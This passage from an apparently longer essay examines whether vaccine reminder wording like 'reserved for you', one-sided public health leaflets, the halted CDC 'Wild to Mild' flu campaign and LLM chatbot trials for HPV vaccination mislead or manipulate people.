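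Even so, the wording may not fully explain the results. Bowen and colleagues noticed that ten of the best 11 sets in the Walmart study sent texts on more than one day, while ten of the worst 11 sent them on a single day. More than 300,000 patients received the 11 multi-day sets, but that was not enough to show which set was best. If wording made no difference, the "waiting for you" set would still have had about one chance in 11 of ranking first. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence for reminding people twice and moderate evidence for telling them that the shot is theirs.

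### Whether anyone reserved a dose

Two of the 19 sets came from a smaller trial within the clinic experiment. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) compared texts telling some patients that a flu shot "has been reserved for you" with texts telling others that flu shots "will be available." Both groups also got a photograph of a vaccine vial, and the researchers added the words "your flu dose" to the picture in the "reserved" version.

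Neither Buttenheim and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues describe clinics setting doses aside, and the results make it unlikely that they did. About 35 percent of the patients who got the "reserved" text were vaccinated at their appointment, so if the clinics had held a dose for each of them, almost two thirds of those doses would have been left over.

A clinic with plenty of vaccine could fairly reply that the text was true in the sense that mattered, since any patient who came in and wanted a shot would get one. Similarly, a restaurant that is never full can promise a table to everyone who calls without giving them reason to complain. But it would be odd for the restaurant to text people who hadn't called and tell them that a table had been reserved for them, because they would naturally assume that somebody had done something on their behalf.

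"Waiting for you" is easier to defend than some other versions, because it implies little more than that the pharmacy has the vaccine in stock. For example, Senderey, Ohana and colleagues (2022) tested a COVID-19 reminder in Israel that described the vaccine as "reserved for you today," which suggests that tomorrow may be too late.

An organization that really does hold doses or appointments for people can honestly tell them that these are reserved. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations* reports a trial with 2,000 employees of a health system that had a COVID-19 vaccination policy. After two weeks, 36.3 percent of the text message group had complied, compared with 31.8 percent of the others. The trial did not separate the effect of the reservation from that of the reminder.

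### What a reader might take from the word

Whether "reserved for you" manipulates patients depends on how it gets them vaccinated, and there are several possibilities.

The most ordinary explanation for the texts' effect is that they remind patients. Many people mean to get a flu shot and forget. A patient who acts on a text sent the day before the appointment has not made a mistake or been tricked. Reminding probably accounts for most of the effect, since plainly worded reminders worked too.

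Patients might also take the text as a recommendation. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2018), in *Choice architecture 2.0*, argue that people facing a choice often try to work out what the person who arranged it believes and intends. A patient could reason that if the clinic has a shot ready for her, it must think she should have one. She would be right, and her doctor's opinion is a good reason to get vaccinated. The Communication Initiative's *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*, a summary of the Walmart study, lists the implied recommendation among the researchers' suggested explanations. Another is that "waiting for you" makes vaccination sound quick and easy, which would also be a good reason to get vaccinated if it is true.

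But the researchers' most frequent explanation is ownership. *A Field-Tested Messaging Technique to Boost Vaccine Uptake* (2021), a guide for other campaigns from the Behavior Change for Good Initiative, which ran the experiments, advises them to use "reserved" or "waiting for you" on the grounds that people come to think of a reserved vaccine as their own and don't like to lose it. Psychologists call this the endowment effect. A patient who turns down the shot on Tuesday can usually have an identical one on Friday, so she has lost nothing. If she gets vaccinated to avoid that supposed loss, then on Noggle's account the text has manipulated her, though only through a small mistake. She may just feel that the shot is hers without forming a belief about it, which would be a case of what Blumenthal-Barby calls bypassing reasoning.

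The texts are harder to defend under the trickery account, which considers what the sender thinks of the response. Patel and colleagues support their explanation with an article on the endowment effect whose title begins with "Anomalies." Someone who regards a reaction as an anomaly and picks a word to produce it comes close to trying to get people to reason badly. But the texts pass Scanlon's narrower test, since a patient who comes in expecting a shot will get one.

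Buttenheim and colleagues also hoped to draw on the norm of reciprocity, the feeling that one should return a favor. It would be reasonable for a patient to feel slightly obliged to use a vial that a nurse had put aside, but if nobody put one aside, the patient feels obliged to return a favor that never happened.

A clinic should worry most that the text makes patients think they have been singled out. Duckworth and Milkman report that follow-up experiments found that the wording conveyed a sense of exclusivity, which contributed to its success. This is plausible, since in the experiments in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, people would pay more for a good as more people were barred from getting it. But clinics offer flu shots to practically everyone. If a patient accepts one because she thinks few others can get it, the text has misled her about a simple fact. This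 is clearly manipulative on Noggle's account, and also on the trickery account if the sender knew.

Klenk's account does not distinguish between these possibilities, because the organizers compared the texts by counting vaccinations. On this account, even a plain reminder would be manipulative if the agency sent it only because it scored best. That seems too harsh on a text that only tells people about flu shots at their clinic. But the account does identify a similarity between the "reserved" text and the plain reminder, since the researchers could not have learned from the vaccination counts which of the two was misleading people.

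### Later tests

The trial by Buttenheim and colleagues is the cleanest test of the word "reserved" because its two texts were nearly identical. Of the patients who read that a shot was reserved, 34.6 percent got one, compared with 33.2 percent of those who read that shots were available. The 1.4-point difference could easily be chance, but it could also be real, since the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3.2 points.

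The texts asked for a yes or no reply, and the wording clearly affected the replies. When the text said "reserved," 31.5 percent of patients answered yes, compared with 26.5 percent when it said "available." Patients who answered yes were far more likely to get vaccinated, and the researchers conclude that the wording works by getting people to say yes. But many of those patients must have been planning to get the shot anyway, since "reserved" produced five extra yeses per hundred patients but, at best, one or two extra vaccinations.

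Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, tested a related phrase, "claim your dose," in texts about COVID-19 boosters. They analyzed 314,824 patients at UCLA Health, a large Californian health system. Reminders raised booster uptake by 1.13 percentage points. Uptake was about 0.8 points higher with texts that used the ownership phrase than with texts that didn't, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the texts differed in other ways. For example, the ownership texts told patients that their medical records showed they were eligible, and the simplest reminders didn't. In a planned comparison, uptake was 0.37 points higher when texts with a doctor's recommendation also included the ownership phrase and a booking link, but that difference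 could have been chance.

The same study gives reason to choose messages by their effect on behavior rather than by other measures. Texts that corrected misconceptions about boosters raised people's stated intentions in an online experiment, but in the field they did no better than a simple reminder. This counts against O'Keefe's finding that intentions are a good guide to which message will change behavior. Experts also chose poorly. When asked to choose among three texts, 60 percent picked one that promoted the booster and the flu shot together, which was the only one of the study's 14 texts that did not do clearly better than sending no text.

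The largest test of reminders, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), involved 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. Of those who got no text, 5.09 percent had a COVID-19 booster within 30 days. The eight sets of texts raised this by 1.05 percentage points on average, and most of the gain remained after 90 days, so the texts hadn't merely hurried people who would have come in later. Every set told customers that a booster was "waiting for you," so the experiment can't show whether those words helped. The rest of the wording mattered little, since after correcting for chance, the worst set had about 80 percent of the effect of the best.

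One of the eight sets offered a free ride to the pharmacy and back. The text told customers that the ride "has been reserved for your booster appointment" and gave each of them a personal code, so "reserved" referred to something real. Behavioral scientists expected the offer to raise the vaccination rate to about 12 percent, and lay people expected about 25 percent. The actual rate was about 6 percent, not detectably higher than with the basic reminder.

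The newest trial of reminders doesn't isolate the effect of ownership wording. *Narrative Reminder Recall to Improve Pediatric Influenza Vaccination* (Williams, Kurlandsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that sent texts and short digital stories to the caregivers of children in Denver during the 2024–25 flu season. These children were 63 percent more likely to get a flu shot than children whose caregivers got the usual care, but the pilot included only 200 children, so the true effect may be much smaller. Only 7 percent of the caregivers watched any of the stories, which suggests that the texts caused most of the increase.

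The effect of reminders has replicated well across different years and vaccines, and among people who had already received many messages about vaccination. The additional effect of ownership wording has replicated less consistently and is probably between zero and 1.5 percentage points.

### Using a winner nobody can explain

Suppose a patient asks her clinic why it told her that a shot was reserved for her. The clinic can truthfully answer that more people get vaccinated when it does. That shows the text is useful, but she may have been asking whether it misled her, which vaccination counts can't show. Falk's team had the same problem with its brain scans, which could pick out an advertisement without showing what was good about it.

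A clinic can justify most of the benefit without knowing why the winning text did best. If the average set of texts raises vaccination by 1.8 percentage points and the winner's true gain is between 2.0 and 2.2, a clinic that texts 100,000 patients will get 1,800 extra vaccinations from an ordinary reminder and another 200 to 400 by using the winner. The 1,800 are easy to justify, because everyone understands how a reminder works. The few hundred are worth having too, and may keep someone out of the hospital. But they are all that the clinic gains by choosing the text on its results, and they are also the vaccinations most likely to depend on a false impression. Both gains serve the same good purpose, but that purpose is a weaker defense of the extra few hundred, because the clinic doesn't know how the winning text produced them.

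A clinic that doesn't know why a text works also can't tell which patients it will work for. In the trial by Buttenheim and colleagues, 36.2 percent of white patients who got the "reserved" text were vaccinated, compared with 31.2 percent of those who got no text. Among Black patients the figures were 30.4 and 32.4 percent, so the text may have done nothing for them. This result was exploratory, and Patel and colleagues found no significant differences by race across all 19 sets. But if the difference is real, one explanation is that some patients didn't believe the clinic had reserved anything for them, and a clinic should want to know that before it sends the text again.

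The ethics board waived patients' consent because the experiment posed minimal risk, which was reasonable for a few texts about flu shots. Most patients probably wouldn't mind learning that "reserved" was a figure of speech, but they might be bothered that the sender chose the word to make them feel they would be losing something. Researchers can involve the audience earlier. For *The AuTOMATIC trial*, a study of reminders about childhood vaccines in Australia, a community group of 12 people helped write the texts, and a survey of 89 parents helped select them. This lets people object to a wording before anyone measures how well it works, though it isn't a full endorsement test.

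Better experiments of the usual kind won't solve the problem. Bowen and colleagues recommend that future megastudies send more patients the texts that seem to be working best as results come in. In their simulations, this increased the chosen text's advantage over the average text by 11 to 59 percent. The method would find effective texts faster, but it wouldn't show why they work, and neither would software that picks a different text for each person.

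A clinic could check fairly cheaply whether "reserved" misleads patients. It could ask a few hundred of them what they thought the word meant. It could also send half its patients the winning text and the other half the same text with an added sentence saying that the clinic has enough vaccine for everyone. If both halves get vaccinated at the same rate, the text works without the false hint of exclusivity, and the clinic can keep the added sentence. If the rate is lower in the second half, the clinic will know that some of its patients came in because they misunderstood.

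## Accurate but one-sided health information, from screening leaflets to COVID-19 vaccines

Critics could point to a specific problem in the most doubtful messages so far, such as a risk that looked bigger than it was or a shot "reserved for you" that nobody seems to have set aside. A plain leaflet about cancer screening usually has no such problem, since its sentences are true and its tone is calm. If accurate content is enough to keep a message from being manipulative, leaflets like this should be the safest health messages.

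In *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Rebecca Brown objects that public health messages about risk seem to give a balanced picture but often don't.

### What health materials leave out

Brown had already collected examples with the psychologist Mícheál de Barra. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) describes twelve common practices that can mislead people, mostly without false statements.

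One way health information can be accurate but one-sided is by recommending something without saying how much good it does. On its web page on cervical screening, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) urged women not to put off the test and called it one of the best ways to protect themselves from cervical cancer, but gave no figure for how much it would lower their chance of dying from the disease. The only figure its breast screening page gave for the benefit was that screening saves around 1,300 lives a year in the UK. A woman can't work out her own chance of benefiting from that unless she also knows how many women go for screening.

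Other materials include figures, but flattering ones. The NHS told readers that exercise could lower their risk of early death by "up to 30%," which is the most optimistic estimate. Around a fifth of the claims that Brown and de Barra analyzed on public health websites used an upper or lower limit in this way. The NHS also called exercise a "miracle cure" and cited medical proof that active people have a lower risk of depression. A review of trials found that about one in four people who took up exercise had a meaningful improvement in depression. The effect was about half as large when the assessors didn't know which patients had exercised.

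Other health messages are one-sided too. De Barra and Brown (2023), in *Public health communication should be more transparent*, report on 2,500 claims by health organizations, which rarely told people how uncertain the benefits of changing their behavior were.

An omission doesn't prove that readers end up with false beliefs, so someone has to check. Researchers did this for an American Diabetes Association website that listed "diabetes myths," such as that people with diabetes can't eat sweets or chocolate. The myths were false only on a technicality or an uncharitable reading, but the word "myth" implied that they were plainly wrong. People who read them knew less about diabetes afterward.

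It is harder to tell whether anyone means to mislead. Philosophers use the word "paltering" for misleading someone on purpose with a true statement. The owner of an unreliable car palters if he answers a buyer's question about breakdowns by saying that the car drives very smoothly. Brown and de Barra stop short of accusing health agencies of this, partly because the agencies' staff may have copied the figures from medical journals that present them in the same way. That is a good defense on the trickery account of manipulation, which depends on what the influencer thinks, but a weaker one on Noggle's account, because the reader makes the same mistake whether or not the staff meant to mislead.

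### A 25 percent benefit and a 0.1 percent risk

Brown gives an example of how true numbers can mislead. An agency announces that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25 percent and carries a 0.1 percent risk of liver injury. Anyone who compares the two numbers will think the benefit is 250 times as large as the harm.

The comparison is meaningless, because the numbers measure different things. The 25 percent is a relative risk reduction, which compares people's risk on the drug with their risk without it. The 0.1 percent is an absolute risk, and means that 1 in every 1,000 people who take the drug will have a liver injury. To compare them, a patient also needs the baseline risk, which is the chance of a heart attack without the drug:

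heart attacks prevented per 1,000 people = 1,000 × baseline risk × 0.25.

Brown doesn't specify a baseline, so the table tries three.

| Risk of a heart attack without the drug | Heart attacks per 1,000 people without it | Heart attacks per 1,000 people with it | Heart attacks prevented | Liver injuries caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 20 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 75 | 25 | 1 |

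The agency's announcement is just as true at a baseline of 2 percent, where the drug prevents five heart attacks for every liver injury it causes. Many patients would accept that ratio, but it is far below 250 to 1. Of every 1,000 people who take the drug, 980 would not have had a heart attack without it, and 15 have one despite taking it. The announcement is also true at a baseline of 0.4 percent, where the drug prevents one heart attack for each liver injury and a sensible patient would want to know how bad the injury is.

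An opponent of the drug could use the same trick in reverse. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would have a liver injury without the drug, and 11 in 10,000 would have one with it. The opponent could then say, also accurately, that the drug makes liver injury eleven times as likely and prevents a heart attack in only 0.5 percent of patients.

This practice, which Brown and de Barra call mismatched reporting, is common in medicine. One review found it in about half of cancer screening guidelines. The *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, three leading medical journals, used it about a third of the time when they described the benefits and harms of treatments. Even without a mismatch, a relative figure can make a small benefit sound large. If mammography cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25 percent, that can mean that 3 women in 1,000 die of it instead of 4.

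Suppose an agency tests two leaflets about mammograms, one with the 25 percent figure and one with the 3 and the 4. An expert checking them for accuracy will approve both. If the agency then uses whichever leaflet brings in more women, it will probably use the one with the 25 percent figure, because that sounds more impressive. This can happen without anyone at the agency wanting to mislead women. If leaving out a harm or using a bigger-looking number raises uptake, an agency that chooses leaflets by uptake will gradually end up with ones that do both, even though every sentence in them is true.

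### Brown's case against "sneaky" persuasion

Brown argues that persuaders want a particular result, so they select reasons that favor it, and that this selection distorts the evidence even when every reason is a good one. In an example Brown takes from McKenna, a doctor keen on assistive technologies tells a patient named Craig a lot about their benefits and very little about their downsides. McKenna counts this as persuasion. Brown agrees but thinks it can also be manipulative, because Craig may end up mistaken about what reasons he has.

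People who inform others also have to leave things out, but they select what readers would consider relevant given the readers' own values, and they aim to give an accurate understanding. They can also make recommendations, because many readers will want to know what the experts advise. Whether an omission is manipulative depends on why the communicator made it, which is a good answer to Witte's view that every message manipulates because it leaves something out.

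People generally assume that others are telling them what is relevant, an idea Brown takes from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory. If someone asks a friend whether she is going on a picnic and she replies that it's pouring with rain, he understands that she isn't going. The same assumption leads people to draw conclusions from what others don't mention. If Craig's doctor mentions no downsides, Craig will reasonably conclude that there are none worth mentioning.

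Health leaflets encourage the same assumption. They use neutral, mildly scientific language, some numbers, and claims about how rigorous their sources are, so readers expect a fair summary. An agency that picks the contents to change readers' behavior is taking advantage of that expectation, which Brown calls "sneaky" persuasion. It breaks the norms that make communication possible, because if enough people did it, nobody could rely on what anyone told them.

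A lurid advertisement can therefore be more honest than a sober leaflet. Nobody would have mistaken California's anti-smoking advertisements, with their limp cigarettes, for a balanced review of the evidence. Brown argues that the purpose of campaigns that shame people is obvious, but doesn't claim that they are harmless.

Brown accepts that sneaky persuasion would be less wrong if readers already expected a sales pitch from health agencies and discounted what they read. Brown also accepts that finding out how many readers do this would take research. But when expectations are mixed, Brown thinks agencies should assume that readers expect balance, because misleading someone who expects honesty is worse than being honest with someone who expects a sales pitch.

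That seems right, but it makes sneaky persuasion a different fault from manipulation as Noggle defines it. Suppose a leaflet about the measles vaccine leaves out a rare side effect, and a parent who reads it correctly concludes that the benefits far outweigh the harms. The parent can still complain about the agency's honesty, because it offered a fair summary and didn't provide one. The woman who goes for a mammogram because she thinks it saves one woman in four has a stronger complaint, since the leaflet gave her a false belief and she acted on it.

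### The case for persuading people anyway

Most ethicists who have written about health campaigns are more lenient than Brown. In a 1987 article on government campaigns, the bioethicist Ruth Faden allowed persuasion as long as it did not undermine people's understanding. Rossi and Yudell (2012) reviewed the objections to persuasion in *The use of persuasion in public health communication* and concluded that it is sometimes a problem but not inherently one. According to Brown, they accept persuasion as long as it doesn't coerce or control people.

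Brown thinks these writers make persuasion look innocent by defining it as influence through reasons, which leaves out much of what real campaigns do. But Faden's condition is quite strict if taken seriously. An advertisement that gives the 25 percent and 0.1 percent figures fails it unless patients know their baseline risk, so Faden and Brown should agree about that case.

They are more likely to disagree about a campaign like the one Brown invents. In it, an agency asks smokers to imagine how devastated their families will be if they die young. It also lists what the country could buy with the money it spends on treating smokers, such as better subsidized school meals. Brown worries that some smokers will think the money saved would actually go to school meals. This is a reasonable worry, since the agency doesn't know where the money would go. Brown also worries that smokers will feel pressure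 out of proportion to their reasons to quit. This is less convincing, because a family's grief is a good reason to quit, and a smoker who has never thought about it understands his situation better once he does.

The communication researcher Thomas Hove argues that respecting people's autonomy doesn't always mean giving them facts alone, although campaigners widely assume that truthful, substantive information is the way to respect it. He points out that some people have little motivation to work through information, and some would rather not make the decision at all. An ethics of health communication, in his view, should therefore leave room for messages that simply direct people to do something.

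Hove has a point. A parent up at three in the morning with a feverish child wants to know whether to call a doctor and has no use for a table of relative risks. But Brown can accept this, because a short instruction isn't presented as a summary of the evidence. Brown objects to agencies that give slanted summaries. An agency can also serve readers who want the figures by putting them below the advice.

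Brown allows that persuasion might be justified in an emergency, especially when people's choices could harm others. This exception covers some vaccines, since an infected person can infect others, but not a leaflet about breast screening, because a woman who skips screening puts nobody else at risk.

### Who decides what well-informed people would accept

Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, take a position between Brown and the defenders of persuasion. Several of them work at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, so they are writing partly about their own job. They think informing and persuading are both reasonable goals, but that a health authority should try to persuade people only if it is confident that the likely advantages outweigh the disadvantages and that most well-informed people would agree with its reasons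 for doing so. Persuasion is easier to justify when the evidence is strong, the danger is serious, and the behavior affects others. Even then, the authority should make its reasons public and must not distort the evidence.

This is a version of the endorsement test, and it gives sensible results in clear cases. The advantages of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine clearly outweigh the disadvantages, so fully informing parents will also tend to persuade them. For some women, it isn't clear that the advantages of breast screening outweigh the disadvantages, so a campaign to raise attendance will look very different from material that helps women decide.

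The difficulty is that the authority applies the test to itself. In a case Oxman and colleagues mention, the FDA made the manufacturers of two flu drugs, Tamiflu and Relenza, state on the label that nobody had proved the drugs reduced complications. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the same government, was free to claim that they reduced complications and saved lives. Staff at both agencies presumably believed that well-informed people would agree with them. European law forbids misleading advertising by companies, but such rules don't apply to health authorities, so there is little to stop an overconfident authority from misleading people.

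The test is also loose, because it is about whether people would accept the reason for persuading them and barely covers the method. Oxman and colleagues describe an American campaign that compared face masks to helmets and seat belts. Masks were already compulsory in most public places, but only 66 percent of residents said they always wore one. The campaigners chose the comparison because a survey had shown that it was effective. Most well-informed people might have agreed that the state had good reason to promote masks and still thought the comparison unfair.

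Oxman and colleagues want the people affected to take part in these decisions. An agency could go further and let those people apply the test themselves. It could choose members of the audience at random, show them the full evidence and the proposed message, explain how it picked that message, and ask whether they object. Someone independent would have to summarize the evidence, because the agency could slant the summary too.

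Even when a panel is well informed, majority approval doesn't answer the minority's complaint. Suppose 60 percent of the panel approve of a screening leaflet that leaves out the harms, and the other 40 percent say they would have declined screening if they had known about those harms. The leaflet passes, but it gets women like the 40 percent to accept screening they would have refused if they had understood it, and these women most needed the missing facts.

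### What candor about COVID-19 vaccines cost

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Anthony Fauci, the chief medical adviser to the US president, suggested that herd immunity would require about 60 to 70 percent of people to be vaccinated. He later acknowledged that he had based such figures partly on what he thought people were ready to hear. Brown and de Barra classify this as a noble lie, which is more serious than a slanted leaflet, but both rest on the assumption that people will do the right thing more often if they are told less.

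Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. The team, from Aarhus University in Denmark, registered its plans in advance and ran experiments with more than 13,000 people. Half of the participants were Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The researchers compared vague messages about vaccines with transparent ones that disclosed either good or bad features of a vaccine.

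The officials were partly right, because telling people about a vaccine's negative features could make them less willing to accept it. But it also increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't raise acceptance, and it made people less trusting and more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

The sample was large and representative, so the finding about trust deserves some weight. But the researchers measured what people said about vaccines, not how many got one. Petersen's team expects openness to help when people need another dose or another epidemic arrives, which is plausible, but these experiments can't show it.

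Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments exactly. In the nearest comparison, University of Cambridge researchers found that balanced messages did not substantially reduce trust compared with persuasive ones, according to The Communication Initiative's *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence*. This result is weaker because it shows only that balanced messages do little harm to trust, not that they help it.

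*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 61 percent felt that key information had been missing, and about 91 percent blamed communication they couldn't understand. People aren't always good at explaining their doubts, and some may have given a respectable reason for a view they already held. Adding more facts could also make messages harder to understand, which was the more common complaint.

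These findings are a problem for an agency that measures only uptake. Suppose it sends a candid message to 100,000 people and a vague one to another 100,000, and the candid message brings in 1,000 fewer people. The agency will drop the candid message. But suppose candor would also have made people trust the agency more, and that this trust would have brought in 300 extra people in each later campaign. By the fourth of those campaigns, the gains would have exceeded the initial loss, but the agency will never find this out because it stopped counting after the first campaign.

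An agency could also measure trust, which would be an improvement. But a message can raise trust without deserving it. An agency might discover that admitting a vaccine can cause a sore arm makes its other claims more believable, and then disclose the sore arm while omitting a rarer and more serious risk. Disclosures are already being tested for their effect. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports a randomized trial of ways to present the risk of side effects, and describes such framing as another kind of nudge that could increase vaccination. An agency that chooses a disclosure for its effect has the same reason to slant it as any other message chosen that way.

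### The American flu campaign that stopped in 2025

In 2023 the CDC launched a campaign called "Wild to Mild," which paired pictures of a wild animal and a cute one, such as a lion and a kitten. The message was that a flu shot can make the illness milder even if it doesn't prevent it. In February 2025 the government stopped the campaign, and officials said they wanted messages about "informed consent" instead. They seemed to be asking for what Brown recommends.

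The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, at first disputed the story. NPR's *Trump administration yanks CDC flu vaccine campaign* (2025) relied on two anonymous CDC employees and a recording of a February 19 staff meeting. An HHS spokesperson replied that CDC officials hostile to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the new health secretary, were falsifying the guidance they had received. Fierce Pharma's *CDC’s ‘Wild to Mild’ flu vaccine campaign muzzled amid HHS handover* quotes a narrower denial that anyone had told the CDC to take down the campaign's web page.

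Emails that became public in June 2026 settle most of this. Debra Houry, formerly the CDC's chief medical officer, gave them to Democratic staff on the Senate health committee, who summarize them in *Emails Revealing Secretary Kennedy’s Politicization of CDC* (2026). In one, a CDC employee wrote that Andrew Nixon, the communications director at HHS, had asked the agency to withdraw its flu advertising and "anything encouraging shots or vaccinations." Nixon confirmed in another email that this was "a direct ask from Secretary Kennedy." The staff are Kennedy's political opponents, but they quote Nixon's own email. The denial about the web page may have been literally true, since the request was about advertising, in which case it was a clear example of paltering.

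The evidence about what was meant to replace the campaign is less direct. CIDRAP's *ACIP postponement, shelving of CDC vaccine campaigns stir fears* cites a report by the news site STAT, which said CDC officials had heard that Kennedy wanted future campaigns to promote informed consent. Gounder, in *What the CDC Emails Show*, found the same plan in the released emails.

There were serious arguments for Kennedy's side. Informed consent is a legal and ethical requirement in medicine, and a vaccine is a medical treatment with some risks. Kennedy has also said he wants "radical transparency" to restore trust in the CDC, and Petersen's team used the same phrase for the policy their experiments support. The campaign did aim to influence people. Erin Burns, a CDC communications official, had called it very successful because people understood and "were swayed by the message." The lion and the kitten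 also didn't show how much milder the flu would be, or for how many people.

The CDC's defenders could answer that the campaign corrected a mistake. Some people who catch the flu after a shot conclude the shot was useless, when it may have kept them out of the hospital. The campaign also stopped at a bad time. More than 50,000 people had entered the hospital with flu in a single week that month, the most in 15 years. Kevin Griffis, then the CDC's communications director, warned in writing that stopping in the middle of the season carried "significant reputational risk." Tina Tan, the president of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, objected that Americans would have fewer tools for making decisions with their doctors.

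In Brown's view, "Wild to Mild" was slightly objectionable at worst. Nobody mistakes a picture of a kitten on a train for a summary of the evidence, and the campaign's main point was true and useful. If the pictures exaggerated the benefit, the CDC could have added a number. Consent was also a poor reason to stop the campaign, because patients give it at the clinic to the person vaccinating them, and seeing an advertisement beforehand doesn't commit them to anything.

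The order also went much further than Brown would. It covered anything that encouraged vaccination, but Brown says agencies that inform people can still make recommendations.

### Using "inform, don't persuade" selectively

An official who sincerely believed that the government should inform people without persuading them would apply that rule to every subject, but Kennedy's department did not. KFF Health News' *Under Kennedy, America’s Health Department Is in the Business of Promoting Kennedy* reports that in 2025 the department looked for contractors to make "viral" and "edgy" content urging Americans to exercise. Before taking office, Kennedy had said on a podcast that the country needed an ethic that nobody is a good parent unless their children are physically active. There may be good reasons to promote exercise this way, but it is forceful persuasion.

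The rule can also be a cover for persuading people in the opposite direction. Griffis told KFF Health News that Nixon had considered an "informed choice" campaign that would put more emphasis on vaccine risks. KFF's reporters had seen communications that supported this account, but Nixon called it "categorically false." Kennedy has suggested that the country might be better off if fewer children got a flu shot, as CBS News reported in *RFK Jr. says it may be "better"*. He also claimed there was "no scientific evidence" that the vaccine prevents hospitalizations or deaths in children, which contradicted earlier CDC guidance.

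A flu message could easily discourage vaccination without a single false sentence. Some studies have linked flu shots to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve condition. An advertisement could state that, describe the symptoms, and advise people to discuss the risk with a doctor. It could leave out that, as the reporter Beth Mole explains, studies find the link inconsistently, and when they do find it, it amounts to one or two cases per million shots. By comparison, the 50,000 hospital admissions in one week of February 2025 come to roughly 150 for every million Americans. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a shot doesn't prevent every admission and some of those patients had probably been vaccinated. But a reader who learns only about the nerve condition, or only about the 25 percent, will get the balance badly wrong.

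A message that looks like information can still be persuasion, because Brown's distinction depends on how the sender selected the facts. An official who picks facts to lower vaccination is persuading people just as much as one who picks them to raise it. A fair message about the flu shot would include how many serious illnesses it prevents and how many harms it causes per million people. It could then recommend the shot, as most doctors would.

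The department sometimes abandoned accuracy as well. In November 2025 the CDC changed a web page to say that vaccines may cause autism. That claim is false, which is reason enough to object to it without a theory of persuasion.

Many Americans got neither kind of message. Kovac reported in September 2026, in *Top medical leaders urge Americans to get their flu and COVID shots*, that the administration had so far given no guidance on flu, COVID or RSV vaccines for the coming season, and that medical leaders were making the case for vaccination themselves. Flu then arrived weeks early and, according to Goodman (2026) in *The CDC stays quiet on flu*, caught many people unaware and unprotected when they would normally have been hearing constant reminders.

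## Chatbots that try to persuade parents to accept the HPV vaccine

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot built on an LLM can ask parents what worries them and respond to that. Researchers have tested whether such chatbots can persuade parents to accept the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. The vaccine prevents about 90 percent of the cancers linked to HPV, but only around 60 percent of American adolescents have had it.

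Getting parents to accept the HPV vaccine is a good aim, and the facts favor the vaccine, so an honest persuader would have little need to mislead. But a chatbot writes new messages in every conversation, and no official reads them before they reach the parent.

### Three trials

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, recruited parents of girls in ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China, where families pay for the vaccine themselves. They randomly assigned 180 classes, giving parents in half of them access to a chatbot for two weeks while the rest got only the usual local promotion. By the end, 7.1 percent of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had got their daughters vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent of the 1,377 parents in the other group.

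Most of these were appointments. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received a shot, partly because the version of the vaccine that parents preferred was scarce and could take six months or more to get.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have changed many minds. The share of parents willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and confidence in the vaccine rose by similar amounts. But nearly three quarters of the parents were willing at the start, and 49 percent of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 percent of the other group. So the chatbot may mostly have helped willing parents act. Hou and colleagues also sent parents the link every four days, and they acknowledge that these reminders alone may have raised interest. Texts about flu shots raised vaccination by about two percentage points without any conversation,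 so the reminders may have caused part of the 5.3-point gain in China.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomized 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not, or might not have, been vaccinated against HPV. Some parents got no message. The rest spent at least three minutes either reading their own government's material or chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote in its usual style to some parents and kept its replies short and conversational with others.

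Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year, from 0 to 100. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the official material raised ratings by 13.5 points compared with no message. The usual-style chatbot raised them by about as much, and the conversational one by 5 points less than the material. After 45 days, only the material had a detectable effect (5.9 points). No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message, though 45 days is a short time to look for a difference.

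The largest trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025. They had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and were not already strongly inclined to vaccinate. Some chatted with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which tried to persuade them. Others read a CDC brochure or chatted with the model about something unrelated. Both the persuasive chat and the brochure raised intentions to vaccinate, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

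### Why the comparison group decides the headline

| Trial | What the chatbot was up against | How the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Usual local promotion | 5.3 percentage points more vaccinated or booked |
| Sehgal and colleagues | No message | Higher intentions at first, no effect at 45 days |
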